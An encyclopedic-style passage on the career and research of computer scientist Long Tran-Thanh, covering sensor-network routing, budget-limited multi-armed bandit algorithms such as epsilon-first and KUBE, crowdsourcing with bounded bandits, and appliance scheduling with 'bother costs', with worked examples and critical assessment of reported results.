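# Long Tran-Thanh: career and research from Southampton to Warwick

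## Education in Budapest and the start at Southampton, to 2010

Long Tran-Thanh is a computer scientist who works on online learning (how a program learns while making decisions), game theory, and multi-agent systems (in which many programs or people act at once and affect one another's results). He is a professor at the University of Warwick in England, whose *Staff in Computer Science* page lists him as Deputy Head of Department (Research).

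He seems to have studied in Budapest before he came to England. *Long Tran-Thanh*, a profile on the organisation-chart website The Org, lists a high school diploma in mathematics from the Fazekas Mihály school and an MSc in computer science from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. It also lists software development at CERN and a software engineering job at Microsoft's Hungarian consultancy. The profile gives no dates, so it is unclear whether the jobs came before or after the degree, and a site of this kind is weak evidence for any of it. The Budapest degree is consistent with his first papers, which he wrote with János Levendovszky, a researcher at the same university.

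### Routing with János Levendovszky

Those papers are about wireless sensor networks, in which small devices measure their surroundings and pass the readings by radio from one device to the next until they reach a base station. Most of the devices run on batteries. In *Plug-and-Play Power Resources and Agent-Based Coordination*, Weddell, Teacy and colleagues call the power supply a major constraint, because batteries run down and someone has to replace them.

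*A novel reliability based routing protocol for power aware communications* (Tran-Thanh and Levendovszky, 2009), presented at a conference in Budapest in April 2009, proposes a protocol that chooses a message's path based on reliability while accounting for power consumption. *Fading-aware reliable and energy efficient routing in wireless sensor networks* (Levendovszky, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2010) extends the subject to fading, the way a radio signal weakens and recovers as obstacles and reflections change along its path.

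Making message delivery more reliable usually takes more energy. If a message needs three hops to reach the base station and each hop succeeds 95% of the time, the message arrives only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). To get 95% overall, each hop has to succeed about 98.3% of the time, which usually requires a stronger signal that drains the battery faster. The best route for one message can also be bad for the network if every message takes it and the devices along it run out of power first. Levendovszky worked on this problem for years. In *Novel Reliable and Energy-Efficient Routing Protocols for Wireless Sensor Networks*, Almazaideh and Levendovszky (2020) state it as a constrained optimisation problem in which the network must last as long as possible while meeting a reliability level fixed in advance.

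Two more papers with Levendovszky came out in 2010. One covered time-dependent schemes for collecting sensor data, and the other covered delays and server updates in multiplayer games on mobile networks. In his *List of Publications*, Tran-Thanh marks himself as a lead author on all four papers.

### The agents group at Southampton

By the time most of these appeared, he had moved to the University of Southampton for a doctorate in the School of Electronics and Computer Science. According to Research Features, a magazine that profiles researchers, his supervisors were Nick Jennings and Alex Rogers, and the degree dates from 2012. He probably began the doctorate in 2008, judging by his university email name, ltt08r. The digits look like the year of entry, since a fellow student who finished in 2009, Johnsen Kho, had jk05r.

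Jennings and Rogers worked on agents, meaning anything that has its own information and decides for itself what to do. They studied how to get many agents to produce a good result together without a central controller that has all the information. Sensor networks suited the group well because each device has information only about its own battery and surroundings, and radio contact uses a lot of power.

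Kho had already worked with both supervisors on how often a sensor should take readings. *Decentralised Control of Adaptive Sampling in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Kho, Rogers and Jennings, 2009) gave an algorithm that collected information worth about 75% of the best possible total. The time needed to compute that best total grows exponentially, which rules it out in practice. Tran-Thanh joined for the next step, in which the sensors also had to relay one another's data.

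### Cameras that share their batteries

*Distributed Adaptive Sampling, Forwarding, and Routing Algorithms for Wireless Visual Sensor Networks*, by Kho, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, models a network of cameras that can each take pictures at one of several rates. More pictures carry more information, but a picture from a camera with a good lens and a good view counts for more. The model therefore gives *c* pictures from camera *i* a value of α<sub>i</sub>*c*, where the weight α<sub>i</sub> is between 0 and 1.

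Each camera also has an energy budget *B*<sub>i</sub>, and two activities draw on it. To take a picture and send it costs *E*<sup>S</sup><sub>i</sub>. To receive someone else's picture and pass it on costs *E*<sup>F</sup><sub>i</sub>. A camera that takes *c*<sub>i</sub> pictures and forwards *f*<sub>i</sub> must therefore satisfy

$$c_i E^S_i + f_i E^F_i \le B_i .$$

The goal is to maximise the total value of the pictures that reach the base station. A picture lost on the way adds nothing to that total, but it has still used energy at every camera that handled it. Kho and colleagues found that in an earlier protocol that Jennings had helped to design, a device could send valuable data towards neighbours whose batteries were already empty.

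The problem resembles the standard multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag of limited capacity with exactly one item from each of several categories to maximize total value. Here each camera's possible rates form a category. The usual tool for such problems is dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers and uses them to solve larger ones. The paper's contribution was to spread this computation over the cameras.

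Take first the case where each camera has a single "parent" to which it sends everything, so that the network is a tree with the base station at its root. The algorithm makes three passes. In the first, each camera tells the cameras below it how much energy it has and what forwarding costs it. In the second, starting from the outermost cameras, each one works out the most valuable data it could deliver for every amount of energy it might spend. It begins with its own pictures and then brings in its children one at a time:

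$$T[m,k] = \max_{0 \le r \le k} \{\, T[m-1,r] + V_m[k-r] \,\}$$

*T*[*m*,*k*] is the best value available from the camera's own pictures and its first *m* children at energy level *k*. *V*<sub>m</sub>[*k*−*r*] is the best value that child *m* can supply if the camera keeps the remaining *k*−*r* for forwarding. In the paper's worked example, a camera gets a value of 14.56 if it spends two units of energy on its own pictures. If it spends one unit on its own pictures and one on its child's, it gets 12.34 + 6.98 = 19.32, so it plans to split the energy. The camera restates its results in terms of its parent's energy and sends them to its parent. In the third pass, the base station picks the best overall plan and sends instructions back down. The cameras send pictures only after this pass. Planning uses little energy by comparison, because the planning messages are far smaller than the pictures.

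Real networks usually contain loops, and a camera may be able to send data through several neighbours, so the second algorithm also chooses the route. To keep this manageable, Kho and colleagues let data travel only towards cameras that are fewer hops from the base station, and they keep each camera's pictures together as one bundle. Even so, a camera with *p* possible parents and *d* cameras behind it has up to *p*<sup>*d*+1</sup> ways to send the bundles on. With two parents, that makes 4 ways if there is one camera behind it and 1,024 if there are nine.

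They compared the algorithms on randomly generated networks, with 20 possible picture rates per camera. Flexible routing delivered about twice as much information as a tree in which each camera had picked its parent arbitrarily. It also needed about a hundred times as much communication and computation. Its planning messages took up a few megabytes, compared with a few tens of kilobytes for the tree, and each camera needed close to 100 milliseconds of processing, compared with less than one. They compared the two only on networks of up to 21 cameras, because flexible routing became too slow on larger ones. The tree algorithm ran on networks of up to 60. A naive scheme, in which each camera divided its energy equally between itself and the cameras behind it, did badly throughout.

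These results all come from simulations with no broken cameras or lost messages, so the factor of two is best read as a comparison between algorithms under clean conditions. A less prominent result may be more useful. When the cameras happened to choose good parents, the tree algorithm performed nearly as well as flexible routing with no extra overhead. Much of the gain might therefore be available to anyone who could find a good tree with little overhead, a problem the paper leaves for later work.

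Kho and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop on agent technology for sensor networks. A two-page version appeared the same year at the main agents conference in Budapest, and a longer one, *An Agent-Based Distributed Coordination Mechanism for Wireless Visual Sensor Nodes* (Kho, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2009), appeared in *The Computer Journal*. Kho's doctoral thesis, *Decentralised control of wireless sensor networks* (2009), includes the same results.

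### Bandits, exploration and regret

The camera model assumes that each camera has its own α<sub>i</sub> in advance and can use it to value pictures before taking them. This assumption is important to what Tran-Thanh did next, because someone who puts a camera in a new place doesn't have that number and can learn which pictures are worth taking only by having the camera take some.

The standard model for this kind of situation is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with an average the learner doesn't know. Each choice is called a pull, and the learner sees only the reward from the arm it pulled. It can explore by pulling arms to learn about their average rewards, or exploit by pulling the arm that looks best so far.

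Suppose a learner has 100 pulls to divide between two arms. Arm A pays 1 pound half the time, arm B pays 1 pound 70% of the time, and both pay nothing otherwise. Someone who knew the averages would pull B every time and expect 70 pounds. Regret is the difference between 70 pounds and what the learner's policy earns on average.

The learner could also try each arm ten times and then stay with whichever paid more, tossing a coin if they tie. The ten pulls of A cost it 2 pounds on average compared with B. Ten pulls are few enough that it will pick the wrong arm about 18% of the time, which costs another 16 pounds over the remaining 80 pulls. The expected regret is therefore about 4.9 pounds. With only two pulls of each arm, the test costs less, but the learner picks wrongly about 35% of the time and the regret rises to about 7.1 pounds. With thirty pulls of each, it rarely picks wrongly, but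 it has pulled the worse arm thirty times, and the regret is about 6.4 pounds. The best amount of exploration is somewhere in between and depends on the gap between the arms, which the learner doesn't know.

Good policies for the standard problem avoid a fixed test period. Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues (2010) mention two in *ǫ–First Policies for Budget–Limited Multi-Armed Bandits*. An upper confidence bound policy scores each arm by its estimated reward plus a margin that shrinks as the learner pulls that arm more often, and pulls the arm with the highest score. Rarely pulled arms have wide margins, so they get tried again. The other policy, ε<sub>n</sub>-greedy, pulls the best-looking arm most of the time and a random one otherwise, with random pulls becoming rarer over time. Both policies end up pulling the arm with the highest average reward nearly all the time, which is the right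 behaviour in the standard problem.

### Why a battery breaks the standard problem

For a sensor, the arms are actions such as taking a sharp picture, taking a rough one, or forwarding a neighbour's data. Each uses a different amount of energy from the same battery. In the standard problem, pulling an arm uses no resources, so the learner never has to stop because it has run out.

Suppose a sensor's battery holds 12 units of energy. A sharp picture gives an average reward of 5 and uses 4 units, while a rough one gives 2 and uses 1. A standard policy favours the arm with the highest average reward, so it settles on sharp pictures and collects 15 from three of them, when twelve rough pictures would have given 24. Choosing by reward per unit of energy fixes this mistake, but the sensor still has to learn the rewards, and learning uses the same battery. Trying one sharp picture gives 5 and leaves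 8 units, so even if the sensor takes only rough pictures from then on, it finishes with 21 instead of 24.

In the standard problem, a wasted pull uses one turn, and the number of further turns is unlimited. A sensor running on a battery has limited energy, so each measurement it makes to learn reduces the number of actions it can take later, and a measurement that uses a lot of energy reduces it by several.

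Other researchers had already limited exploration by giving the learner a fixed budget for trying out the arms. Once that budget is gone, the learner in their models exploits the best arm without using any more resources. This suits a firm that runs a trial before committing itself, but not a sensor, which keeps using resources with every action after it has finished learning.

In 2010 Tran-Thanh and his colleagues at Southampton published the budget-limited bandit, a model in which exploration and exploitation draw on a single budget. In *AI bandits on a budget*, a short account for general readers, Tran-Thanh (2014) writes that the model was inspired by sensor networks that must learn what to do before their batteries run out, and by online advertising, where a firm pays for banners before it knows how many people will click on them.

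## Doctoral research on learning under a fixed budget, 2010 to 2012

In the 2010 model, each pull of arm *i* uses a fixed amount *c*<sub>i</sub> of the learner's budget *B* and gives an average reward of *μ*<sub>i</sub>. The learner stops once the remaining budget is too small for another pull. The budget and rewards are in different units, such as joules and pictures, so the learner can't subtract the amount used from the reward.

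Suppose first that the learner does know the averages. Tran-Thanh and colleagues pointed out that it then faces the unbounded knapsack problem. Unlike in the camera networks' knapsack problem, one may pack any number of copies of each item. Each arm is an item, its average reward is the item's value, its cost is the item's weight, and the budget is the bag's capacity. If the learner pulls arm *i* a total of *x*<sub>i</sub> times, it has to

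$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i \mu_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i c_i \le B ,$$

where every *x*<sub>i</sub> is a whole number.

The best solution may use several arms. In the paper's example, arm X gives 9 on average and costs 4, Y gives 1.5 and costs 1, and Z gives 2 and costs 1. With 15 units left, the best plan is to pull X three times, which uses 12 units, and spend the other three on Z, for an average total of 33. If the learner has measured X well but Y and Z badly, and estimates Y's reward at 1.76 and Z's at 1.74, it will spend the last three units on Y and earn only 31.5 on average.

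In the standard problem, the learner only has to find the best arm, so its estimates of the poor arms can stay rough. Tran-Thanh and colleagues concluded that a learner with a budget has to estimate every arm well, because any of them may belong to the best combination. They also concluded that upper confidence bound policies wouldn't work with a budget, because those policies concentrate on a single arm. Their work two years later showed that this second conclusion was too pessimistic.

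### Epsilon-first

Their first algorithm, epsilon-first, spends a share ε of the budget on exploration, pulling all the arms in turn until that share runs out. If one pull of every arm costs 30 units in total and the exploration budget is 300 units, each arm gets ten pulls. The algorithm then takes each arm's average reward so far as its estimate and spends the rest of the budget on the combination that looks best.

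Finding the exact best combination is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Epsilon-first therefore uses a shortcut based on density, an arm's average reward divided by its cost. It pulls the arm with the highest estimated density as often as the budget allows, then does the same with the densest arm that still fits the remaining budget, until none fits. In the example above, the densities of X, Y and Z are 2.25, 1.5 and 2, so the shortcut finds the best plan.

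The shortcut can also miss the best total. If one arm gives an average reward of 9 for 4 units of budget, another gives 11 for 5, and 15 units remain, the shortcut pulls the first arm three times for 27 and leaves 3 units unused. Three pulls of the second arm would have earned 33. However, the shortfall is always less than the average reward from one pull of the densest arm, so it matters little when the budget is large.

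Tran-Thanh and colleagues proved an upper limit on the algorithm's regret, which they call loss. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every pull costs more than 1 unit. With probability (1 − β)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the number of arms and β is a small number of one's choice, the regret is then at most

$$2 + \varepsilon B D_{\max} + 2B\sqrt{\frac{-\ln \beta}{\left\lfloor \varepsilon B / \sum_{j} c_j \right\rfloor}} .$$

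With six arms and β = 0.01, for instance, the limit holds with a probability of about 94%. The 2 allows for budget left over at the end of each phase. *D*<sub>max</sub> is the difference between the highest and lowest densities, so the next term is the most the learner can lose while exploring. The last term covers what it loses afterwards because its estimates are wrong. The denominator is the number of times the learner pulls each arm while exploring, and more pulls improve the estimates.

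A larger ε therefore increases the loss from exploration and reduces the loss from bad estimates. If *C* is the cost of pulling every arm once, and one ignores the rounding, the limit is lowest at

$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{C \ln (1/\beta)}{B\, D_{\max}^2}\right)^{1/3} .$$

Both kinds of loss then grow in proportion to *B*<sup>2/3</sup>. If the budget becomes eight times as large, the best ε halves and the limit on regret becomes about four times as large, so regret shrinks as a share of the total reward. But the best ε depends on *D*<sub>max</sub>, which is unknown when ε has to be chosen.

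Tran-Thanh and colleagues tested epsilon-first on simulated bandits with six arms, using budgets from 400 to 4,000 and an ε of 0.1. They compared it with ε<sub>n</sub>-greedy, which they had adjusted to favour the arm with the best reward per unit of cost. When all the arms cost 3 or 4 units, the two did about equally well. When four arms cost 2 or 4 units and the other two cost 16 and 20, epsilon-first had 50% less regret. In the most extreme test, where four arms cost between 1 and 5 units and the other two cost 120 and 150, it had 80% less regret.

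One run from the extreme set, with a budget of 3,500, suggests why. The best plan pulls the 150-unit arm 23 times and uses the remaining 50 units for twelve pulls of a 4-unit arm and two of the 1-unit arm. Epsilon-first came close to this plan. The other policy settled early on two inferior arms and never tried the 150-unit arm.

The set-up made exploration unusually easy, though. The expensive arms gave average rewards of 14 and 18 with a variance of only 0.1, so one pull of each was enough to measure them well. Epsilon-first's exploration budget covered little more than that, since a tenth of 3,500 is 350 and pulling all six arms once costs 283. With a total budget of 400, the exploration share is 40, which is too little to pull either expensive arm. The 80% figure might be much lower with noisier rewards.

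### KUBE and fractional KUBE

Epsilon-first stops learning when exploration ends, even if later rewards show that its estimates were wrong. In *Knapsack Based Optimal Policies for Budget–Limited Multi–Armed Bandits*, Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues (2012) replaced it with two algorithms that learn until the budget runs out. The main one, KUBE, is short for "knapsack-based upper confidence bound exploration and exploitation". It pulls every arm once and then repeats these steps:

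1. Add a margin to each arm's average reward so far. At step *t*, an arm with *n* pulls gets a margin of √(2 ln *t* / *n*).
2. Use these upper confidence bounds as item values, and solve the knapsack problem for the remaining budget with the density shortcut.
3. Draw one arm at random, with probabilities proportional to the number of times each arm appears in the solution.
4. Pull that arm, subtract its cost from the budget and update its average.

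KUBE stops when it can't afford even the cheapest arm.

Suppose a learner has made 99 pulls and has 15 units left. Arm A costs 4 and has averaged 0.8 over 49 pulls, while arm B costs 3 and has averaged 0.4 over 50. Both margins are about 0.43, so the upper bounds are 1.23 for A and 0.83 for B, or 0.31 and 0.28 per unit of cost. The shortcut fits three pulls of A and one of B into the 15 units, so KUBE pulls A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. If the learner had pulled A 79 times and B 20, B's margin would be about 0.68. B would then have the higher bound per unit of cost, and the shortcut would choose five pulls of B, so KUBE would be certain to pull B.

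Fractional KUBE pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound per unit of cost, without the packing or the random draw. The name comes from a version of the knapsack problem that allows fractions of items, where the best solution is to fill the whole bag with the densest item.

This is an upper confidence bound policy with costs added, close to what the 2010 paper had ruled out. It works because the best combination of arms beats repeated pulls of the densest arm by no more than about one pull's reward. With 15 units left in the earlier example, pulling only X earns 27 and the best combination earns 33, so the gap of 6 is large. With 1,503 units, they earn 3,375 and 3,381, so the same gap is small relative to the total.

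The simpler algorithm, fractional KUBE, is also faster, because at each step it only has to find the arm with the highest density, which takes time of order *K* for *K* arms. KUBE has to sort all the arms by density, which takes time of order *K* ln *K*.

### Why the regret is logarithmic

For KUBE, Tran-Thanh and colleagues proved that the regret is at most

$$\left(\frac{8}{d_{\min}^2} + \left(\frac{c_{\max}}{c_{\min}}\right)^2\right) S \,\ln\frac{B}{c_{\min}} + S\left(\frac{\pi^2}{3}+1\right) + 1 .$$

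Here *d*<sub>min</sub> is the difference in density between the densest arm and the next densest, and *c*<sub>max</sub> and *c*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest costs. *S* adds up how much less reward the other arms give than the densest arm and how much more they cost relative to it, counting only the arms that are worse in each respect. The limit for fractional KUBE is the same without the term (*c*<sub>max</sub>/*c*<sub>min</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. Both limits grow with ln *B*. When the budget rises from 1,000 to 8,000, *B*<sup>2/3</sup> quadruples but ln *B* rises by 30%.

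Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues (2012) give the proofs in a longer paper with the same title. They first count how often the learner can mistake an inferior arm for the densest one. After about 8 ln *T* / *d*<sub>min</sub><sup>2</sup> pulls of the inferior arm, where *T* is the total number of pulls, its margin is too narrow to make up for the difference in density. From then on, the learner makes the mistake only if an estimate falls outside its margin. Such errors become rare so quickly that their expected number stays below π<sup>2</sup>/3 however long the learner continues.

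KUBE's random draw can also select an inferior arm. When *r* pulls remain, the probability of drawing an arm other than the one that looks densest is at most (*c*<sub>max</sub>/*c*<sub>min</sub>)<sup>2</sup>/*r*. Summing 1/*r* over all the pulls gives another logarithm, which accounts for the extra term. The proof also has to handle the fact that *T* depends on which arms the learner pulls, unlike in the standard problem. Tran-Thanh and colleagues show that the expected number of pulls is at most a logarithmic amount below *B* divided by the densest arm's cost.

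No algorithm can improve on logarithmic growth in general. If all the arms cost the same, the problem becomes the standard bandit, for which Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of pulls. But the constant in front of the logarithm can be large. If the two best densities differ by 0.01, 8/*d*<sub>min</sub><sup>2</sup> is 80,000, and the limit gives little information about modest budgets.

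In simulations with 100 arms, the algorithms did much better than these limits suggest. KUBE had up to 70% less regret than epsilon-first, and fractional KUBE up to 50% less. KUBE and fractional KUBE performed similarly when costs ranged from 5 to 10, but KUBE had up to 40% less regret than fractional KUBE with costs from 1 to 10, and about 30% less with costs from 1 to 20. KUBE did better even though fractional KUBE has the lower proven limit, and Tran-Thanh and colleagues concluded that the limits aren't tight.

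They also plotted regret divided by the logarithm of the budget and found that it levelled off, as the theory predicts. The plots are weaker evidence than the proof because the budgets went up to only 4,000, and first pulls used a large part of every run. With costs from 5 to 10, pulling each of 100 arms once uses about 750 units.

The paper acknowledges reviewers from two machine learning conferences in 2011 who found flaws in an earlier version. AAAI, which runs the conference where the revised version appeared, gave it one of two honourable mentions in the conference's Outstanding Paper Award for 2012. Programme committee members had recommended papers for the award during blind review.

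### Random costs, several resources and changing rewards

KUBE requires a fixed and known cost for each arm, a single resource, and average rewards that stay the same. Many problems don't meet these conditions. When a shop tries out different prices, for example, each offer uses up an item of stock only if the customer accepts, so the cost of an offer is random. *Thompson Sampling for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2015) handles random costs with a method that draws a plausible value for each unknown average and acts as if the draws were correct. *Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits with Budget Constraints*, a later paper by Li and Xia, addresses problems with more arms than can be tried.

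*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) was the broadest extension. Its model allows any number of resources, each with its own budget, and a pull can use a random amount of each. The process ends when any resource runs out.

Combinations of arms matter much more when there are several resources. Suppose a learner has 100 units of each of two resources. One arm uses a unit of the first resource per pull, another uses a unit of the second, and both give a reward of 1. Pulling only one arm earns 100, while alternating earns 200. With a single resource, the advantage of a combination never grows with the budget like this. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore needed algorithms that search over mixtures of arms. One of their algorithms keeps a price for each resource and adjusts it over time. It pulls the arm with the best ratio of reward to total price, using optimistic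 estimates of both reward and consumption. This resembles fractional KUBE with a changing price in place of a fixed cost.

For *m* arms, a smallest budget of *B* and a best possible expected reward of OPT, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{m\,\mathrm{OPT}} + \mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{m/B} ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. If OPT grows in proportion to *B*, regret grows roughly with the square root of the budget. That is faster than KUBE's logarithm, but the limit holds however close together the arms are, whereas KUBE's becomes useless when *d*<sub>min</sub> is tiny. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

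Tran-Thanh returned to the single-budget problem with two researchers at the University of California, San Diego. *Unifying the stochastic and the adversarial Bandits with Knapsack* (Rangi, Franceschetti and Tran-Thanh, 2018) dropped the assumption of fixed averages. In its adversarial version, an opponent chooses every reward and cost before the learner starts, and regret is the learner's shortfall against the best single arm in hindsight.

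Their algorithm EXP3.BwK gives each arm a weight and draws arms at random, mostly in proportion to the weights but with a small minimum probability for each. After a pull, it divides the reward by the cost and by the probability of drawing that arm, then raises the arm's weight according to the result. Dividing by the probability means that each observation of an arm pulled one time in ten counts ten times, to make up for the rounds in which the algorithm didn't pull it. Earlier work on the adversarial problem had used reward minus cost and assumed that the reward was never smaller than the cost. Rangi and colleagues objected that the two often can't be compared, as with a website's click rate and the space an advertisement takes up.

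With *K* arms, EXP3.BwK has regret of order √(*BK* ln *K*), and no algorithm can do better than order √(*KB*). A second algorithm, EXP3++.BwK, achieves the same rate as EXP3.BwK against an opponent and a rate of order (ln *B*)<sup>2</sup> when the averages are fixed. The latter rate is somewhat worse than KUBE's ln *B*, but EXP3++.BwK can be used without finding out in advance which situation applies.

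All these results assume that a single pull uses only a small part of the budget. Rangi and colleagues proved that if costs can be as high as *B*<sup>α</sup>, an opponent can force a regret of at least that order. With a budget of 10,000 and costs of up to 1,000, regret can be of order 1,000, while the square root of the budget is 100. Researchers working on the general model still cite the KUBE paper, for instance in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) and *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025).

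### The thesis

Tran-Thanh came to the University of Southampton in 2008 to begin his doctorate, according to a university announcement (2013). The announcement describes his thesis, *Budget-limited multi-armed bandits*, as a study of bandits under several kinds of constraint, including budgets and restrictions on pulling arms.

The thesis received an honourable mention for the 2012 dissertation award of ECCAI, the European association for artificial intelligence. ECCAI's *2012 AI Dissertation Award* page lists Tias Guns of KU Leuven as the winner and Markus Brill of the Technical University of Munich as the other honourable mention. In 2013 Tran-Thanh was runner-up for the Distinguished Dissertation Award, which the British Computer Society runs with the Council of Professors and Heads of Computing. His was one of four dissertations that the judges considered exemplary. A 2024 biography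 from the University of Science, Ho Chi Minh City, lists both awards as honourable mentions.

The British judges praised the thesis for its theoretical contributions and practical solutions. Southampton reported interest from online keyword bidding, unmanned vehicle coordination, and crowdsourcing, but the AAAI papers of 2010 and 2012 had tested their algorithms only in simulations.

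## Research fellow and lecturer at Southampton, 2012 to 2019

After his 2012 doctorate, Tran-Thanh stayed at Southampton as a senior research fellow on ORCHID, a project on teams of people and software agents, and then became a lecturer. The dates of these posts are approximate. He lists Southampton modules from 2015 to 2019 and a Warwick module from 2020, so the lectureship probably began around 2015. He taught algorithmics, machine learning, and online and reinforcement learning, among other subjects.

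Jennings led ORCHID, which ran from January 2011 to the end of 2015, according to Sampson in *Research to redefine human machine relationship*. It had £10 million in funding. Lowry (2015) reports that half came from EPSRC, the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, and the rest from the project's partners. About 60 researchers from Southampton, Oxford and Nottingham took part, along with companies such as BAE Systems. In one study, they explored how software could help plan rescues, using a mobile game in which first responders and a headquarters work together to rescue casualties.

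ORCHID used the term "human-agent collectives" for groups in which people and software keep forming and changing working relationships, instead of people simply giving machines instructions. According to UKRI's grant record, *Human-Agent Collectives*, the project aimed to develop a science of such groups that would help people avoid building unsafe or unreliable ones.

### Hiring workers of unknown quality

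The budget-limited bandit model nearly describes the problem of an employer who hires freelancers online. Each worker is an arm, an hour of work is a pull, and the hourly rate is the cost of a pull. The employer finds out how good a worker is only by paying for some work. However, the best plan often spends almost the whole budget on one arm, and a worker can work only a limited number of hours.

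*Efficient Crowdsourcing of Unknown Experts using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2012) therefore added a limit on the number of pulls of each arm. Tran-Thanh wrote it with Sebastian Stein, a colleague at Southampton, and with Rogers and Jennings. Tran-Thanh and colleagues also presented the work in a poster on ORCHID's website. In 2014, Tran-Thanh, Stein and colleagues published a longer version, *Efficient crowdsourcing of unknown experts using bounded multi-armed bandits*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

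If worker *i* charges *c*<sub>i</sub> an hour, produces work of average quality *μ*<sub>i</sub> and can work at most *L*<sub>i</sub> hours, an employer who knew every *μ*<sub>i</sub> would have to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \mu_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i c_i \le B, \quad 0 \le x_i \le L_i .$$

This is the bounded knapsack problem, in which each item has a limited number of copies. Like epsilon-first, the bounded epsilon-first algorithm spends a share ε of the budget on trials. It then hires the worker with the best estimated quality per dollar for as many hours as that worker has, then the next best, and so on until the money runs out.

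Suppose an employer has $1,000 left after the trials. Worker A charges $10 an hour, produces 0.6 units of quality an hour and is available for 30 hours. Worker B charges $20, produces 0.9 and is available for 100 hours. A produces more quality per dollar, so the algorithm buys all 30 of A's hours and spends the other $700 on 35 hours from B, for 49.5 units in total. Hiring only B would produce 45 units, and hiring only A would produce 18.

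Tran-Thanh and colleagues proved that, with probability at least β, the regret is at most

$$2 + \frac{c_{\min}\mu^*}{c^*} + \varepsilon B d_{\max} + 2N\sqrt{\frac{B \sum_j c_j}{\varepsilon} \ln\frac{2}{1-\beta^{1/N}}} .$$

Here *μ*\*/*c*\* is the quality per dollar of the best-value worker, *c*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest hourly rate, and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the largest difference in quality per dollar between any two workers. As with epsilon-first, the last two terms cover the losses from exploration and from bad estimates, and with the best ε the limit grows in proportion to *B*<sup>2/3</sup>.

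For an ordinary project the limit is too loose to be useful. If 20 workers apply at $20 an hour and the employer has $5,000, the employer can buy 250 hours of work, and so at most 250 units of quality. For a probability of 90%, the last term of the limit alone is at least 138,000, whatever the value of ε. Support for using the algorithm on real projects therefore has to come from the experiments.

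For these, Tran-Thanh and colleagues took data from oDesk, a site for hiring freelancers. They drew applicants from more than 30,000 Java programmers, using the programmers' advertised rates and ratings from past employers, and repeated the draw 10,000 times for each budget. They set ε to 0.15. The table gives the total quality obtained by the algorithm, its best rival and an employer who knows every worker's average quality.

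| Budget | Bounded epsilon-first | Best rival | Full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 59.9 | 53.3 (trialsourcing) | 98.1 |
| $5,000 | 707 | 397 (bounded KUBE) | 947 |
| $30,000 | 3,834 | 2,721 (bounded KUBE) | 4,917 |
| $100,000 | 11,065 | 6,307 (simplified bounded KUBE) | 14,102 |

Trialsourcing, which a freelancing site had used, gives every applicant one task and then gives the rest to whoever offers the best value. Bounded KUBE, which adds task limits to KUBE, did worse than the simpler bounded epsilon-first algorithm, perhaps because it needs more exploration than these budgets allow. It also took about an hour to run with a budget of $30,000, compared with less than a second for bounded epsilon-first, and was too slow to run at all with $100,000.

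In these tests, the algorithm outperformed the best competing algorithm by 12% to 78% and reached 61% to 78% of the total achievable with full knowledge. The abstract gives higher figures of up to 300% better than existing methods and up to 95% of the optimum. The 95% comes from a separate test with budgets from $5,000 to $20,000, but it is hard to reconcile with the 75% in the table for $5,000.

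The data were also only partly real. oDesk had no figures for how many hours people could work, so Tran-Thanh and colleagues drew each worker's limit at random between 1 and 5,000. When a worker had fewer than five ratings, the researchers used random numbers for the missing ones. More than 96% of the people registered on oDesk in 2013 had never done an hour's paid work there. Unless the Java programmers were much more active than oDesk's users overall, most of the quality scores were largely random.

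The 2012 version was runner-up for the best student paper award at ECAI, the European conference on artificial intelligence, according to Tran-Thanh. In 2021 the journal version won the Prominent Paper Award of *Artificial Intelligence*, which honours papers from the previous seven years. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2021 best paper award winners* (2021) reports that it was one of two winners that year. The committee credited it with the first comprehensive framework for mathematically analysing task allocation in crowdsourcing, and with the bounded bandit model. The University of Oxford's *Professor Alex Rogers wins Prominent Paper Award 2021* quotes the committee on the paper's "significant impact on subsequent work carried out in both industry and academia".

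### When to ask a question

Home automation was another of ORCHID's applications. If electricity costs less at night, a household can save money by running the washing machine then, but software has to identify which changes the household would accept. In *Forecasting Multi-Appliance Usage for Smart Home Energy Management*, Truong, McInerney and colleagues (2013) worked on predicting when people would use their appliances, including how the use of one appliance depends on the use of another.

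Prediction wasn't enough because, according to Research Features, people rejected schedules that looked efficient in simulations but didn't fit their routines. Asking people what they wanted helped, but the questions annoyed them. In *Interactive Scheduling of Appliance Usage in the Home* (2016), Truong, Baarslag and colleagues dealt with this by including a "bother cost" for the time and effort of answering, and their system, iDR, learns when to stop asking.

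As a simplified example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a household would agree to do its laundry at night, which would save it £2 a month. Asking is then worth about 60p a month. If the question annoys the household as much as losing 40p a month would, the system should ask. After several other questions, the annoyance may have risen to 80p, and the system should then keep its current schedule.

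Research Features also reports that the system cut energy consumption in participating households by 35%, which seems to be a misreading. Truong and colleagues found that iDR improved savings by up to 35% compared with the best existing methods, in tests on real-world data. If the best existing method saved a household £10 a month, iDR would save it at most £13.50. Moving a wash to the night may not reduce the electricity it uses.

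Tran-Thanh told the magazine that he planned to try the system in Schoonschip, a floating neighbourhood in Amsterdam, with Michael Kaisers's team at the Dutch research institute CWI. They would first collect data on residents' behaviour and adjust the system to it. In 2018, *Preference Elicitation with Interdependency and User Bother Cost*, by Le, Tabakhi and colleagues, extended the idea to preferences that depend on one another.

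### Opponents who adapt

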